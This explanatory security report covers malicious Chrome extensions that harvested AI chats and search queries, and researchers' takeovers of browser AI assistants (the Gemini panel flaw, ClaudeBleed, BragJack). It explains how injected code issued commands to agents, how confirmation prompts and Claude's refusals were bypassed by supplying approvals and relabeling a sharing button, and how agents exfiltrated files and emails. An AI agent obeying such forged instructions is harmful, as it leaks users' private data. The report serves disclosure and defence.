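OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two malicious extensions. "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI" had over 600,000 users, and "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more" had over 300,000. Both were modified copies of a genuine extension from the company AITOPIA, which adds a sidebar to any website for chatting with popular AI models. The copies kept this feature, so users got a working AI sidebar.

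Both extensions had permission to read every website, and they stole data in the background. When the user visited ChatGPT or DeepSeek, the extensions copied the user's messages and the model's answers from the page. Every 30 minutes they sent this data to the attackers' server, along with the addresses of all the user's open tabs. Those addresses can reveal search terms, the names of a company's internal sites and sometimes a token that identifies a login session.

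After installation, the extensions asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", and collection started if the user clicked yes. Microsoft, which published its own analysis in March 2026, found that later updates switched collection back on for users who had said no. Chrome presumably showed no new permission prompt.

Microsoft analyzed the same two extensions as OX Security. Both reports list the same extension identifiers and attackers' servers, so the 900,000 installations in each report belong to one campaign. Microsoft adds that it saw activity in more than 20,000 business accounts and that the extensions also ran in Edge, which accepts extensions from Chrome's store. OX Security says the attackers got complete conversations, while Microsoft says they got excerpts.

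The number of people affected is probably below 900,000. Removing one of the extensions opened a new tab with a prompt to install the other, so some people presumably installed both. Microsoft also saw AI browsers download the extensions without the user's explicit approval, and took this as a sign that the names and descriptions were convincing. Microsoft doesn't name the browsers or say how often this happened. If it was more than occasional, advising users to choose extensions carefully addresses only part of the problem.

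OX Security reported both extensions to Google on 29 December 2025. Google replied a day later that it was reviewing them, and both were still available then. They had been removed from the store by the time SecurityWeek published *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*. *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users*, a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya dated 27 January 2026, attributes the removal to the researchers' disclosure. Removal from the store didn't solve the problem for people who already had the extensions, and Microsoft's March analysis still gave companies search queries for finding installed copies.

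The larger extension kept its "Featured" badge during the review. The store presents the badge as a sign that an extension follows recommended practices, and according to OX Security, it also moves an extension up in search results. Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) covers a smaller campaign of fake tools for improving ChatGPT, one of which also had the badge. The badge is unreliable as a security check, since malicious extensions carried it in two campaigns within about a month.

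### A search extension posing as Perplexity

In June 2026, Microsoft described another fake from the Chrome Web Store, "Search for perplexity ai". It used Perplexity's branding and a domain that closely resembled the real one. After installation, it opened a welcome page designed to look like a legitimate product's setup.

The extension made itself the browser's default search engine, so whatever the user typed in the address bar went to the operator's server. Because the extension also took over search suggestions, it sent each character as the user typed it, and the operator could read a query the user deleted without pressing Enter. After a search, the browser went on to a genuine search engine and the user saw normal results.

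Microsoft is confident that the operator meant to collect this data, because the extension's files included the operator's own server code, which recorded every request. Microsoft found no proof of password theft and thinks the likely uses were profiling and targeted advertising. It reported the extension to Google, which took it down. Microsoft's account doesn't give a number of users.

The extension asked for host permission only on the operator's own domain, so a user who worried only about extensions with access to every site would have let it through. It also asked for declarativeNetRequest, which lets an extension block, redirect or change network requests. Ad blockers need this permission for legitimate reasons, but it also appears in two of the takeovers below.

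### How close these came to a spoofed sidebar

Neither account describes altered answers. Microsoft says the extensions that collected conversations were designed to observe passively, and the fake Perplexity extension sent people to real search results. None of these cases is therefore a confirmed use of SquareX's attack.

The two AI sidebars, however, came fairly close to the attack SquareX demonstrated. The demonstration left open whether a store would accept such an extension and whether people would install it, but a store did accept the AITOPIA copies, and people installed them. Their operators had a working chat panel on the user's pages, access to every site and a way to push updates. To carry out the attack, they would have had to change what the panel displayed, which is a small step technically.

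Victims of these extensions knew they had added a sidebar from a store, even if they were wrong about who made it. In the attack SquareX describes, however, the victim thinks the panel came with the browser and may never have chosen to install an assistant.

It would also be hard to confirm a case of altered answers. Researchers can find the code that copies chats because it has to be in the extension. But if the attacker's server writes the answers, the tampering can happen on the server, and the extension's code may look much like that of a legitimate chat tool. If an operator altered one answer in a thousand, investigators might find only the data theft.

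### The Gemini panel in Chrome

A fake sidebar has none of the real assistant's powers, so an attacker who wants them has to take over the genuine assistant. Researchers have published several ways to do this.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found the first flaw, CVE-2026-0628, in Chrome's Gemini panel. The panel loads the same Gemini web app that users can open in an ordinary tab. Chrome deliberately lets extensions with the declarativeNetRequest permission change the app in a tab, because changing websites is part of what extensions do. But in the panel, Chrome gives the app extra powers so that Gemini can help with complex tasks. Chrome should have stopped extensions from changing the app there, but it didn't.

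An extension could therefore insert code into the panel and use the panel's powers. Unit 42 showed Google that such an extension could turn on the camera and microphone without asking, read files on the computer and take screenshots of any HTTPS site. The user only had to open Gemini with the button in Chrome's title bar.

The researchers also displayed phishing content inside the genuine panel. Opening the assistant with the browser's own button avoids a spoofed panel, but it did not protect users from this flaw, because the attacker's content appeared in the genuine one.

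Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a browser and recommends it in the same report, but Google's fix is good evidence that the flaw was real.

### Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension, and Chrome is designed to stop one extension from commanding another. In April 2026, the browser security firm LayerX found a way around this protection and named it ClaudeBleed.

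Anthropic's extension accepted messages from Claude's website. It checked that each message came from a page on that site but had no way to check whether Anthropic's code had sent it, so another extension could give Claude orders by running a script in the page.

LayerX says the attacking extension needed no permissions. This is true of the special permissions a developer lists in the manifest, but the extension still had to run a content script on Claude's website, which normally triggers a warning at installation. A warning about a single site is easy to accept, especially for a tool that claims to improve Claude.

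The attacker could then use Claude on sites where the victim was logged in. In LayerX's tests, Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider and took source code from a private GitHub repository. It also summarized the victim's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

As a safeguard, Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, so LayerX's extension had to supply the approvals itself. Claude also consistently refused some actions, such as sharing an organization's files with outsiders. The researchers got past this by changing the labels on the page so that the sharing button appeared to do something harmless. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, considered this manipulation more sophisticated than the injected instructions. LayerX's extension couldn't read Claude's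 panel and had to infer success from results such as a sent email, a limitation that a spoofer doesn't have.

LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the vulnerable part. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, left that part in place but added approval requests in Claude's side panel, where other extensions can't click. This helped users who had Claude ask before acting, but not those who had chosen "Act without asking". LayerX found that a malicious extension could also start a session that behaved this way without the user's consent. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, so the claim that the fix was partial comes only from LayerX.

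Claude for Chrome remained a target and appears in *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), a report on four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days that July.

### BragJack and the four other assistants

In September 2026, the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a method for hijacking AI assistants that it had used on five products. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), each assistant has a part in the browser that can see the screen and take actions, directed by a model on its developer's servers. The part in the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as Gemini's site in Chrome or Perplexity's in Comet.

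The attacking extension needed permission to change web pages and the declarativeNetRequest permission. It used these to insert its own code into the trusted page and issue instructions as if they came from the vendor. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls the technique "Prompt Forcing". Unlike ordinary prompt injection, it lets the attacker supply the whole instruction, such as one to summarize the user's emails and send them out.

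The Chrome case is CVE-2026-0628 again, so BragJack adds four products. Its researcher, Gal Weizman, had already described the Chrome flaw publicly in March.

| Product | Control of the AI agent | Local files | Other access | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | Fix in January 2026; $7,000 bounty |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Screenshots, browsing history, browser profile | $7,000 bounty |
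| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | Fix in July 2026; $5,000 bounty |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | $900 bounty |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | $600 bounty |

The differences seem to come mostly from how much power each vendor gave its assistant. Forever Security considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had built the whole browser around an agent with broad powers. A "No" under local files is only slightly reassuring, since an agent that controls a logged-in browser can still reach the user's mail.

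The evidence is stronger for the Chrome and Edge flaws, which have entries in the public catalogue and fixes from the vendors, than for the other three findings, which rest on Forever Security's own account. The bounties suggest that those vendors accepted the reports, but they don't show that the flaws were fixed, and Trent mentions patches only from Google and Microsoft. The Hacker News is also inconsistent about how many clicks the user must make, giving one in the text and none in the table of capabilities. Opening the assistant may account for the difference, as it does in Unit 42's report on Chrome. The article describes all five cases as demonstrations, not as attacks observed in use.

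### Spoofing and takeover compared

Spoofing needs no software flaw, whereas a takeover works only on people who use a vulnerable version of a particular product. However, an attacker attempting a takeover can request less access. ClaudeBleed needed a script on one website, while a fake sidebar needs access to every site where it will appear.

A takeover also needs much less from the victim. SquareX's spoofed sidebar works only if the victim asks a suitable question and then acts on the answer, which gives them a chance to notice something wrong. The Gemini attack needed one click on a genuine button, and LayerX reports that ClaudeBleed needed no action from the victim. Checking web addresses doesn't help when the assistant sends an email from an account that is already logged in. A password manager or two-factor code doesn't help either, because no new login is needed.

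The damage from a takeover depends largely on what the genuine assistant can access, whereas a spoof exploits only the user's trust in the assistant. These researchers showed that a takeover can read files and control the browser's agent, but not that it can run commands on the computer. SquareX's spoof can do that if the user runs its false Homebrew command. SquareX's separate finding about Comet's MCP interface also involved running commands, but Perplexity disabled that interface. An attacker who wants control of the whole machine may therefore do better with a fake assistant, if they can wait for the user to follow its instructions.

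Safeguards built into the model help only against takeovers that have to work through it. They slowed LayerX down because its extension had to go through Claude. In the Chrome case, the attacker's code used the Gemini panel's powers directly, so a more cautious model wouldn't have protected the user.

Vendors can patch the flaws that allow takeovers. Google fixed the one in Chrome in about ten weeks, and an automatic browser update can then protect most users. But a patch can make an attack harder without removing its cause, as the ClaudeBleed fix did. A patch for one assistant also doesn't protect the others. After Google fixed the Chrome flaw, Weizman applied the idea behind it to four more products.

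Spoofing doesn't stem from a single mistake that vendors can correct. The closest equivalent to a fix is removing the malicious extension from the store, which Google can do only after someone has recognized it as malicious. The AITOPIA copies had 900,000 downloads by the time someone recognized them.
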